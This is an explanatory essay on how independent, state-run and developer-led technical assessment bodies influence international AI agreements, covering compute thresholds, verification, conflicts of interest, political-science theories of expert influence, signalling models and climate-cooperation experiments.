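# How technical assessment bodies shape the content of international AI agreements

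## What assessment bodies do and where their findings enter an agreement

An international agreement is any text in which states make commitments to one another, and a treaty is an agreement that is legally binding. When states negotiate over a hazardous technology, their diplomats rarely know enough to judge what it can do, when it becomes dangerous or whether a breach would be detected. They get that knowledge from technical assessment bodies, which are groups of experts that produce findings for rule-makers. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) traces the UN's model for such bodies to 1955, when the General Assembly created a scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation. AI makes their work harder, partly because governments disagree about what they fear. *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* (Goldberg)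 describes that disagreement as central to the UN's talks and especially wide between developed and developing countries.

As of December 2026 no binding agreement limits the capability of frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. The one general treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, has not taken effect because too few parties have ratified it. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (Portfolio, 2026). In October the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention to have limited effect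 anyway, because it exempts most private-sector activity. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither makes binding rules. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that countries agreed in November to discuss autonomous weapons for two more years, without committing to binding limits. The San Francisco Declaration, from the same month, is about protecting AI supply chains, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (The National, 2026). Other agreements are still only proposals. Britain wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, but *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε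 τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for Foreign Affairs, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI.

### Who produces the findings

An independent body is an assessment body outside the control of any government and of any firm whose products it assesses, though it may depend on either for money or access. One example is the UN panel, which Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* describes as 40 independent experts from every region of the world. A state-run body is part of one government or answers to it. The UK AI Security Institute sits within a government department, and its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), addressed their latest warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, to the head of that government. In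 developer-led assessment, the firm making a system, or an association of such firms, designs and carries out the testing or measurement. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all report tests for dangerous capabilities in the documents they publish alongside their models.

Real bodies mix these kinds. The British government commissioned the first international report on the safety of advanced AI, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes how Britain set the procedures alone and then gave full editorial control to the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Representatives of thirty nations could comment and dissent, and the senior advisers included people from industry. Because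 the labels "independent" and "state-run" fit the report about equally well, it is more useful to ask who pays, who picks the authors, who can change the text and who holds the data.

The meaning of "independent" also depends on who is using the word. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British government offers AI companies its institute's help with "independent evaluation" of their models. The institute is independent of the companies but not of Britain, as a delegation from another country would notice.

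### Assessment, evaluation and verification

People use these three words loosely, and much confusion follows.

A scientific assessment reviews existing research and states what is known, disputed and unknown. It relies mostly on published work, which is a handicap in AI because firms keep much of the newest data to themselves. Pouget and colleagues note that the report Bengio chaired had no mechanism for taking in classified or proprietary data.

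An evaluation tests what a particular AI system can do or tends to do. It can be far more current than a literature review, but it is also more fragile. Scholefield and colleagues observe that changing the wording of the prompts can significantly alter a system's results.

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. Verifiers study a state's conduct and may not need an opinion on how dangerous the technology is. For example, if the concern is that chatbots could help amateurs make biological weapons, reviewers carrying out an assessment would gather the research on whether this happens. An evaluator would test one model on a set of tasks. A verifier would try to find out whether a government had let a firm skip those tasks. Even an excellent evaluation would not help the verifier if nobody had declared the model.

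Velasco and colleagues argue for keeping assessment apart from regulation. Their main example is the radiation committee, which reviews the evidence and leaves standards to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. They say this separation preserves the committee's neutrality and helps states trust its data amid geopolitical tensions. But they also attribute the committee's nearly seventy years of scientific authority to its direct creation by the General Assembly, its stable funding and its clear reporting lines, so its record is weak evidence for separation alone. The separation is also difficult to carry over to AI. In many of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the result of an evaluation determines whether a developer may continue with a model or release it, so whoever runs the test comes close to making the decision.

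### Five places in a text

A technical finding can enter an agreement at five points.

1. The definition of what the agreement covers. Experts can say which systems share the hazardous property and which merely resemble them.
2. The threshold, a measured value at which a duty begins. AI proposals mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, written as a power of ten.
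3. A list or annex. This might name substances, equipment or, for AI, capabilities. The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals works through annexes of this sort and has its own expert committee to review candidates.
4. The verification clause. States rarely promise what nobody can check, so a finding about what inspectors can detect affects how much they will promise.
5. The clause that lets the parties revise the limits, which fixes who may change the numbers and lists, how often and on whose advice.

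An invented clause shows how much factual work a short text can require: *no state shall permit training of a model above X unless Y has been shown.*

Experts disagree about whether "training" in a compute threshold should cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, or also later tuning and the computation the model uses when it runs. If only pretraining counts, a developer could shift work to the later stages and produce an equally capable model while staying below the threshold. An independent scientific assessment could estimate how much those stages generally add to a model's capability, but only the developer knows how the work was divided for a particular model.

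Applying a threshold of X operations requires measuring how many operations a training run used. That number is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip can perform per second, times the share of that capacity in actual use, times the length of the run in seconds. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, run for 100 days at 40 per cent of capacity, they perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. An inspector who could count the chips and knew the dates, but had to guess the share in use at between 20 and 60 per cent, would get a range from 1.7 to 5.2 × 10^25. If X were 3 × 10^25, the inspector could not tell whether the run had exceeded it. The inspector could find out from the developer's logs, if there were reason to trust them.

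The choice of X also needs a reason. Capability tends to rise with training compute, but this is only an observed pattern. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare set their lowest thresholds for regulation anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold spread. Differences that large probably owe as much to how much risk the proposers would accept as to how they read the evidence, and no assessment body can decide for a government how much risk to accept. X will also become outdated as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, then after three years a developer can reach the capability that X was meant to catch with an eighth of X. This is why the agreement needs the revision clause and somebody to keep measuring how much compute a given capability takes.

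Y is probably the most consequential part of the sentence. Suppose Y is "that the model cannot help an amateur build a biological weapon". Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that fails a test of dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, he argues, does not show that a model can get a novice through the laboratory work. Righetti proposes tests that would persuade a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts succeed. He assumes that governments will have to prove danger. The invented clause instead puts the burden of proof on developers, as do Miotti and Wasil, who drafted one of the treaty proposals and want "affirmative evidence of safety".

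Probably no one can supply such evidence at present. The UK institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Its November letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, adds that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If negotiators accept both statements and write Y as "that the model is safe", nobody can satisfy the clause, so it bans everything above X. If they write Y as "that the developer has run the tests in the annex", any competent firm can satisfy it in a few weeks. Whoever advises on what counts as showing Y may therefore influence the agreement more than whoever calculates X.

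The clause also has a timing problem, because it governs training, and before training there is no model to test. Y would have to rest on earlier or smaller models, on the developer's safeguards, or on a forecast of the model's capabilities. Even the campaign group PauseAI, which wants expected capabilities in its threshold, concedes that they are hard to predict.

Finally, "has been shown" does not specify who must do the showing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an answer for American law. Under his proposal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), firms would assess the risks before each new training run, and government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models. An international agreement would also need a way to check that governments comply, because "no state shall permit" is a promise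 by governments, and they will want evidence beyond one another's assurances.

### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone producing a finding stands to gain or lose from the result. It does not imply dishonesty. The most familiar kind is financial. A firm that measures its own model against X may lose a product if the result is high. It may also gain from a strict rule that keeps a smaller rival out of the market, so the firm's bias may not always be towards leniency.

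Staff of a state-run body can have a national conflict of interest even if they own no shares, because they work for a government that may want its companies to lead or its army to keep a weapon. The Los Angeles Times reports that advocacy groups at the autonomous-weapons talks complained mainly of obstruction by Russia, which, like the United States, wants fewer limits on developing such arms. Others at the talks would have been somewhat suspicious of a reassuring technical study from either government, however good it was. Involving more governments dilutes any one country's interest but adds pressure to compromise. Pouget and colleagues mention the accusation that the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summaries line by line, has made overly optimistic predictions in pursuit of political compromise. Yet governments may ignore a panel that excludes them. The Council on Foreign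 Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility as fragile.

Evaluators can also depend on a developer for access to the model, its internal data and the developer's staff, which is a separate problem from having a financial or national stake. An evaluator with neither stake may still soften a finding in order to be given access again. Or it may report frankly on a selective sample, since, as Pouget and colleagues warn, commercial and legal concerns can influence what companies choose to share. Dependence on access therefore needs its own remedies. Publishing an evaluator's sources of funding does nothing about missing logs, whereas a legal right to see the logs might.

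### What would count as influence

To show that an assessment body shaped an agreement, one needs evidence that its finding came before the clause, that the clause matches the finding, and that the clause would probably have been different without it. Dates usually settle the order, and comparing the documents shows whether the clause uses the same number, list or distinction as the finding. Most claims of influence are weakest on the third point. Good evidence for it would be an earlier draft with a different limit, a delegation that changed its position after reading the finding, or a similar agreement that states negotiated without such a finding.

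Velasco and colleagues write that the climate panel's assessments formed the scientific foundation of the Paris Agreement. The assessments did come first, and the claim is plausible, but they do not ask what states would have signed if the assessments had been weaker or absent. Capital FM reported that the UN's AI panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue was scheduled. The timing gave the panel an opportunity to influence governments, but it does not show that the panel did so.

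Sometimes a finding and a clause have a common cause. A government that already wants a rule may commission a study that supports it. The study will then precede the clause and match it closely, even though the clause would have read the same without it. Readers can also miss a finding's influence when it keeps words out of an agreement. If negotiators drop a plan to certify models as safe after evaluators tell them that no test can do this, only someone who has seen the drafts will know that the evaluators changed the agreement.

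## Theories of when expert findings change what states agree to

Political scientists and economists have several theories of when experts change what states agree to, rather than support what governments already wanted. Three matter most for AI. One is about what governments know, another is about how they judge an assessment, and the third is about what the adviser stands to gain.

### Epistemic communities

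Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal International Organization, argues that states often do not know their own interests on technical problems, though many theories of international relations assume they do. Officials who do not know what is thinning the ozone layer, for example, cannot judge whether banning a suspected chemical would be worth the cost to their country. They turn to experts, often only after a crisis has disrupted their habits. The experts explain causes and effects, and the officials use this to work out what their country should want. If the experts also win posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem can outlast the crisis. The officials they have persuaded may then influence other states, and governments that began with different positions can end up wanting similar rules.

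Haas calls a network of experts an epistemic community when its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for valid knowledge, and a policy project. Economists as a whole are only a profession by this definition, but Keynesians could qualify. Researchers who disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is would not form one community, however eminent they were. Haas expects divided experts to have little influence, noting that politics has tended to settle the issue where the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions. He also thinks uncertainty gives experts a chance to influence policy, whereas economists who model known and unknown danger points treat uncertainty as itself an obstacle to cooperation.

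Haas argues that members of an epistemic community, unlike a lobby, would withdraw from the policy debate if the evidence undermined their causal beliefs. His example is whaling, where one contributor to the special issue distinguished the whale scientists from the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners. The contributors looked for expert influence by comparing policymakers in one country over time, and by comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. This is a reasonable way to estimate what would have happened without the experts, although countries that welcome experts probably differ in other ways too.

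The main objection is that governments choose the experts they like and that power decides the outcome. Haas concedes much of this. He writes that some leaders seek advice to justify a policy they already want, and can blame the experts if it goes wrong. Studies of American science policy had found that scientists had at most a slight and passing influence. One contributor, Ikenberry, examined the economists behind the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only on issues that were not politically contested. Haas concludes that the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far their behaviour reflects what experts prefer.

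He answers that leaders in a crisis may not know which policy would keep them in power, so they cannot just choose the advice that suits them. Experts whom a government brought in for political reasons may also change the policy in ways the government never intended. This seems plausible when a problem is new, but less convincing once ministers have worked out how a limit would hurt their own firms or armies.

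The objection and the theory can also both be partly right. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that American experts played a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control. But these experts were a coalition of factions, and Adler describes a "political selection" of their ideas. On this account, governments choose among options that experts developed. Learning how often those options affect the outcome would take many cases, which the research mostly lacks. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, finds that the concept of epistemic communities had developed little since 1992 and that most studies look narrowly at scientists, one case at a time. If researchers pick cases in which experts were prominent, they will tend to find that experts mattered.

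### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Haas explains why governments might listen to experts in general, but says less about why they use one report and ignore another. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, drew on research into water management, farming, fisheries and El Niño forecasts and concluded that a report needs three qualities. It is credible if users think the science is sound. It is salient, or relevant, if it bears on a decision users face and arrives in time. It is legitimate if users think the process was fair and took account of their values and interests.

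The audience judges all three, so the US Congress can rate a report highly while farmers in Zimbabwe rate it poorly. Most users cannot check the science themselves, so they go by who took part, which organisation was involved and whether interested parties seemed to control the result.

The theory also holds that each quality has a threshold, and that a surplus of one cannot make up for too little of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, had scientific backing, but the parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored it because they had little interest in its questions. Under the theory, improving one quality can also weaken another. If officials help to frame the questions, the answers will be more relevant, but the science may look political. Scientists who exclude officials protect their own credibility, but they may answer questions nobody has and leave those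 officials doubting that the process was fair. Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2014), in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, identified four major potential trade-offs of this sort in bodies that advise on biodiversity.

The negotiations over the UN's AI panel show why trade-offs between legitimacy and credibility are hard to settle. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to help guide the panel and have more say in nominating its experts. Governments of the global North strongly opposed any way for governments to influence it. Both sides could claim to be protecting the panel's authority, because developing countries were thinking mainly of its legitimacy and Northern governments of its credibility.

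Sometimes timing eases the conflict. Cash and colleagues describe how the US National Assessment of climate change first gathered regional groups to help choose the questions, then had experts do the analysis.

As Cash and colleagues state it, the theory comes close to redescribing success rather than making a testable claim. They say that thresholds vary between issues and over time, and that their point is only that thresholds exist. An analyst who knows that a report failed can therefore always find a quality it lacked, and can credit any successful report with having enough of all three. In *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015) call the concepts "hazy" and note that they have several meanings.

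Policymakers may not think in terms of credibility, relevance and legitimacy. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* draws on more than seventy interviews with policymakers about urban water and argues that these three qualities mainly reflect scientists' perspective. It proposes applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. Applicability and timing already fall under relevance as Cash and colleagues define it, which suggests that the original terms can be read broadly. The more serious disagreement is that the new list omits legitimacy. Fairness may matter less to a city water manager than to a state about to give up a technology.

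A proper test of the theory would have delegates rate an assessment before negotiations began, and would fix in advance what counted as a low score. It would count against the theory if delegates who had rated the process as unfair still accepted clauses based on its findings. Until someone runs such a test, the three qualities only weakly explain why a panel succeeded, though they are a good checklist for people designing one.

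### How much of an interested adviser's word to believe

Developers of frontier models often know more about them than anyone else and would profit from particular rules. Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from an adviser with this kind of knowledge and self-interest. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most of their models assume either that nobody can check what the adviser says or that the adviser can withhold information but cannot lie.

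*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of claims that nobody can check. Suppose the right limit on some capability is a number, t, between 0 and 1. The developer knows t, but the negotiators know only that every value is equally likely. The negotiators want to set the limit at t, and they dislike an error in proportion to its square. The developer wants the limit at t + b, where b measures its bias, and dislikes departures from that figure in the same way. Everyone knows b, which is 0.1 in this example.

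Negotiators cannot trust an exact report of t from the developer. If they believed its number, a developer that knew the right limit was 0.4 would say 0.5. If they subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, it would say 0.6. A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the developer says only whether t is "below c" or "above c", where c is some cut-off. Negotiators who believe it will choose the middle of the range, which minimizes their expected squared error. They will set the limit at c/2 after "below" and (1 + c)/2 after "above".

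For the developer to use the two messages honestly, it must prefer the lower limit whenever t is below c and the higher limit whenever t is above c. When t is exactly c it must therefore be indifferent. Its ideal limit is then c + b, which has to lie halfway between the two limits on offer:

c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = ¼ + c/2

so c = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The developer can believably say only that t is "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the negotiators then set the limit at 0.15 or 0.65 respectively. If t is 0.3, the developer would like a limit of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. If t is 0.25, it would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so it truthfully says "below". If t is 0.35, it would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully says "above".

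The same reasoning rules out a third message. At any boundary between two believable ranges, the upper range must be wider than the lower one by 4b, which is 0.4 here (0.7 minus 0.3). Three ranges would have widths of x, x + 4b and x + 8b. Their total, 3x + 12b, must equal 1 with x above zero, so b must be less than 1/12, or about 0.083, and here it is 0.1. At b = 0.05 the developer can send up to three believable messages, and at b = 0.01 up to seven. If b is 0.25 or more, the formula for c gives zero or less, so no cut-off exists. Nothing the developer says is then informative, and negotiators do best to ignore it and choose 0.5.

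The developer's bias makes the negotiators less accurate but does not raise the limit on average. With b = 0.1, negotiators set the limit at 0.15 three times in ten and at 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the average of the right limits. Their expected squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if they had no advice and zero if they knew t. The developer also loses from the vagueness of its advice, and would be better off if it could commit to telling the truth.

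In the model, a developer that wants lenient rules conveys more information when it says the limit should be strict than when it says the limit should be lenient. "Below 0.3" leaves a range of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for "above 0.3". This suggests that the developer's statements in favor of strict limits deserve more attention.

Two of the assumptions matter a great deal for AI. The first is that negotiators know the bias. If they think b is zero when it is 0.1, they will accept the developer's numbers without correcting them and set the limit too high, and the result about averages no longer holds. A firm can also be biased towards strictness, so negotiators may not know which way to correct.

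The other assumption is that negotiators have only one adviser and one number to set. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, reviews what happens without it. If two advisers both know the truth and their biases are small enough, negotiators can sometimes learn all of it. If there are several quantities to judge, an adviser can sometimes rank them credibly even when nobody would believe its figure for any one of them. For instance, negotiators might believe a developer that says its model is more dangerous in hacking than in biology, but disregard its opinion of how dangerous the model is overall.

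Sobel also notes that communication can fail even when both sides want exactly the same thing. If negotiators ignore everything the developer says, it has no reason to choose its words carefully, and if its words carry no information, the negotiators are right to ignore them. The experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) confirmed that less information gets through as interests diverge, but the subjects consistently revealed more than the model predicted.

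### When outsiders can check the claims

Negotiators should do much better if they can check what the developer tells them. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that in such cases firms will reveal everything, even if no law requires it.

In a simple model, every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely and higher scores meaning safer. A firm may publish its score or keep quiet, but it cannot publish a false one. If only firms with scores above 50 publish at first, outsiders will assume that a silent firm has a score of about 25, the average of those that remain. Every silent firm with a score above 25 would then rather publish. Once those firms have published, the remaining silent firms average 12.5, and those above 12.5 have a reason to publish as well. This continues until only the very worst firm has nothing to gain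 by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

The argument requires honest scores, but Sobel points out that the firm and its audience must also agree on which results are better. He gives the example of a pianist, who can prove that she plays at least as well as she has just played but not that she plays no better, since the audience may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. A developer that wants to show that its model *cannot* help to build a weapon has the same problem. If the model fails a test, it might lack the ability, or the testers might not have tried very hard. The claim that matters most to regulators is therefore one of the hardest to put in a form that others can check.

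*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling also fails when the audience is unsure what the speaker knows. When a firm publishes no result for a test, outsiders who do not know which tests it has run cannot tell whether it had a bad result or never ran the test.

In the example, suppose that half of the developers have run the test, that outsiders cannot tell which half, and that untested models are as safe on average as tested ones. Many firms are then silent because they have no score to report, so outsiders cannot assume the worst of a silent firm. Instead, they treat each one as if it had the average score of the silent group, which works out at about 41. Firms that tested and scored below 41 therefore benefit from keeping quiet. Even if nine firms in ten have run the test, those with scores below about 24 can still hide them.

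A developer may run dozens of tests and publish only the flattering results. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman who shows a buyer a chart on which one furnace costs less than another over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman may have left out other comparisons that the buyer would want to see.

For this reason, even a clause that only requires developers to run a fixed list of tests has some value. Everyone would know which results should exist, so a missing one would count against the developer. The same would be true if developers had to register each test before running it, as long as someone could check that they were not running others in private.

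### What the theories predict for each kind of body

Haas's theory predicts that an independent body will have influence if its members agree about causes and governments have not yet decided what they want. Members of a panel chosen to represent every region may find it hard to agree about causes. Cash and colleagues' theory predicts that such a panel will do well on legitimacy, though not automatically. Velasco and colleagues note that experts from the global North dominated early bodies such as the UN's radiation committee. On credibility, the Council on Foreign Relations questions whether the AI panel can stay free of industry influence when four of its forty members work mainly for big American technology firms.

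In the economic models, an independent body has a bias close to zero, so governments can believe its exact figures. But it can pass on only what it knows, and developers hold much of the data. The body may do more good by confirming which tests a firm has run than by giving its own opinion, because governments can then learn something from the firm's failure to report a result.

In Haas's theory, a state-run body has the most direct route to influence because its experts already work inside an administration. The objection about power is strongest when these experts try to influence other governments, which they must do through their own. A finding by an American institute may carry weight abroad because it is American. Cash and colleagues would expect the institute's own ministers to find it relevant and credible, but other governments to see it as less legitimate. The Crawford–Sobel model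 leads to a similar result because the institute's bias depends on who is listening. Its own ministers can rely on precise advice, while a rival government should believe only broad statements. If American and Chinese institutes tested the same model and reported separately, negotiators might learn more than from either report alone.

The theories disagree most about assessment led by AI developers. Haas would ask whether a firm's researchers would drop a claim when the evidence turned against it, as members of an epistemic community should, or defend it as a lobby does. The threshold claim of Cash and colleagues implies that governments will disregard the findings, however good the science, if they think the firm controlled the process. The economic models imply that governments will use the findings but give them less weight, relying most on admissions against the firm's interest and on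 results from tests that outsiders knew it had to run. If delegates accepted a clause based on a firm's figures even though they thought the process was unfair, that would be evidence for the economic models.

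## Experiments and statistical studies of expert evidence

Researchers have tested parts of these theories in climate policy, industrial pollution, medicine and banking. Some have studied whether better information helps parties agree, and others what happens to the information when regulated firms produce it or pay for it. None of these studies is about AI, so how well their findings apply to AI negotiations depends on how closely the conditions match.

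### Known and unknown danger points

A country that cuts its pollution bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so each country is tempted to free-ride by leaving the cuts to others. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that the fear of a catastrophe can remove this temptation if everyone knows the threshold that would trigger it. When the countries' combined cuts are only just enough to avoid catastrophe, a country that drops out brings it on itself as well as on the others. Countries then have a coordination problem, in which each will do its part if it expects the others to. If nobody knows where the threshold lies, one country's cuts change the odds of catastrophe only slightly, and countries are again tempted to free-ride.

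Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) turned this argument into a game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, and ten groups played each of the game's four versions. Each player could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the danger point required, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount for themselves, but neither was binding.

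Without a danger point, this is an ordinary free-rider problem. A cheap chip costs its buyer €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to that buyer, although the group receives €0.50 in total. Suppose everyone knows that the danger point is 150 chips, and the other nine players buy 15 each. If the tenth player also buys 15, the ten cheap chips and five expensive ones cost €6. A player who buys none saves the €6 but loses €0.75 in returns from the chips and €15 in the catastrophe, ending up €9.75 worse off. Even a selfish player should therefore buy the chips. But if the other nine buy nothing, one player's chips cannot prevent the catastrophe, so a selfish player buys none.

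Suppose instead that the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. The group would do best to buy all 200, but each chip after the 100th costs €1 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the chip payment. The ten players together gain €2 from each of these chips, so buying one benefits the group even though the buyer loses money.

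The students behaved much as the theory predicts. When they knew both the danger point and the loss, eight of the ten groups avoided catastrophe. In each of the two that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. When they knew the danger point but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided catastrophe. When they did not know the danger point, 16 of the 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at best a one-in-five chance. These 20 groups promised more than the successful ones but bought fewer chips. In the version where only the danger point was uncertain, players proposed a group total of 166 chips on average, pledged about 158 between them and bought 77.

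Barrett and Dannenberg then worked out how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. Let the danger point be equally likely to fall anywhere in a range R chips wide. Near the top of the range, one more chip lowers the chance of a loss X by 1/R, so it is worth X/R to its buyer, plus the direct payment b. If the chip costs c, buying it pays when

X/R + b ≥ c, or R ≤ X/(c − b).

With X = 15, c = 1 and b = 0.05, the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150 chips.

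| Danger point (chips) | Value of the last €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None for certain; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

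Cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the formula predicts. The success rates for the known danger point and the widest range are identical to those from 2012, so they may come from the same groups and should not count as a replication.

Other researchers have since repeated the basic comparison. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* finds that people cooperate less when the danger point is uncertain than when it is known, but more than when there is no danger point, so a vague warning may be better than no warning.

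Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* suggests that knowing the required contribution does not guarantee success when that contribution is high. In this newer experiment, 750 people recruited online played ten rounds in groups of five. Groups that knew they had to contribute 100 tokens, half of what their members held, always succeeded. Only 64 per cent succeeded when they knew they had to contribute 150. When the required amount could be anywhere from 100 to 200 tokens, 28 per cent of groups reached 150. At the lower level, uncertainty made no clear difference to how much people gave, perhaps because the range was narrower than in earlier experiments.

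Some groups learned halfway through that the danger point was closer than they had thought. They began to give more, but only 28 per cent of the groups that learned its location to within 15 tokens reached 150 tokens, and only 36 per cent of those that learned it to within 5 tokens did. Even precise information came too late to change the first five rounds, when they had aimed at a lower target.

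These experiments suggest that an assessment body does more for cooperation by finding out where a danger begins than by refining estimates of how bad it would be. That conclusion may not apply to AI. The students who were unsure about the size of the loss knew it would be at least €10, which was still well worth avoiding. Governments disagree about whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe at all, and the experiment did not test that kind of doubt.

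Severity also matters more in the formula than it did in the laboratory. If X were €150 instead of €15, the range could be up to 158 chips wide, and selfish players would have reason to cooperate even if the danger point could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. A government that expected an enormous loss from AI might also accept limits despite poor information about where the danger begins. This is hard to test in an experiment because it would mean taking €150 from each student.

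If governments do need a precise danger point, they are unlikely to get one for AI. In the game, players cooperated only when they knew the danger point to within about 5 per cent either way. The lowest compute thresholds in AI proposals differ by a factor of ten thousand, and they mark where regulation should start, not necessarily where the danger starts. AI may not even have a single danger point. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that even climate tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to trigger action or to serve as goals for governments.

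The game also leaves out rivalry. No player could gain by going nearer to the danger point than the others, but a government that sees AI as an arms race may expect to gain that way. The players had no reason to doubt the experimenter's account of the range, whereas a panel that announced a danger point for AI would have to persuade governments that it was right and impartial.

Barrett and Dannenberg advise using treaties to change countries' incentives when scientists cannot identify a precise danger point. They suggest measures such as trade restrictions on countries that stay out of the treaty, which the Montreal Protocol used to protect the ozone layer.

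### How climate negotiators responded to forecasts

Negotiators may be less willing than students to accept what an expert tells them. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers at the 2015 UN conference that produced the Paris Agreement. More than half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegation. Each estimated the probability that warming by 2100 would be less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C if countries carried out their pledges. The researchers then showed them 30 climate models' forecasts for one possible path of emissions over the century, and asked them to give the probabilities again, assuming emissions followed that path.

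About 19 per cent of the policymakers adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61 per cent moved towards it, many of them only a short way, and 18 per cent did not move. On the researchers' measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the average policymaker started 0.41 away from the forecast and finished 0.32 away. Negotiators finished somewhat further from it than the other policymakers. The researchers also questioned business students who had spent months preparing to play negotiators in a simulation. These students started with similar beliefs but moved closer to the forecast than the policymakers did.

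Bosetti and colleagues offer several explanations. The policymakers were more confident in their first answers than the students were. Negotiators may also have avoided, perhaps unconsciously, any answer that conflicted with their country's position, which would make it harder for a good report to shift a delegation. Or some policymakers may have ignored the instruction about emissions and answered according to what they expected countries to do, in which case they were not resisting the climate science. The study cannot separate these explanations, and it had no group that answered the second question without seeing the forecasts.

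The researchers did randomise how they presented the forecasts. One group of policymakers saw only the average and a range covering 90 per cent of the models' estimates, a second also saw the outlying estimates, and a third saw every model's estimate as a separate dot. Policymakers who saw all the dots were more likely to move towards the forecast, although this did not hold for warming above 4°C. The format made no significant difference to the students. These results suggest that an AI panel might do better to show its members' separate estimates than a single agreed range, but testing the formats on people who negotiate AI agreements would be a better guide.

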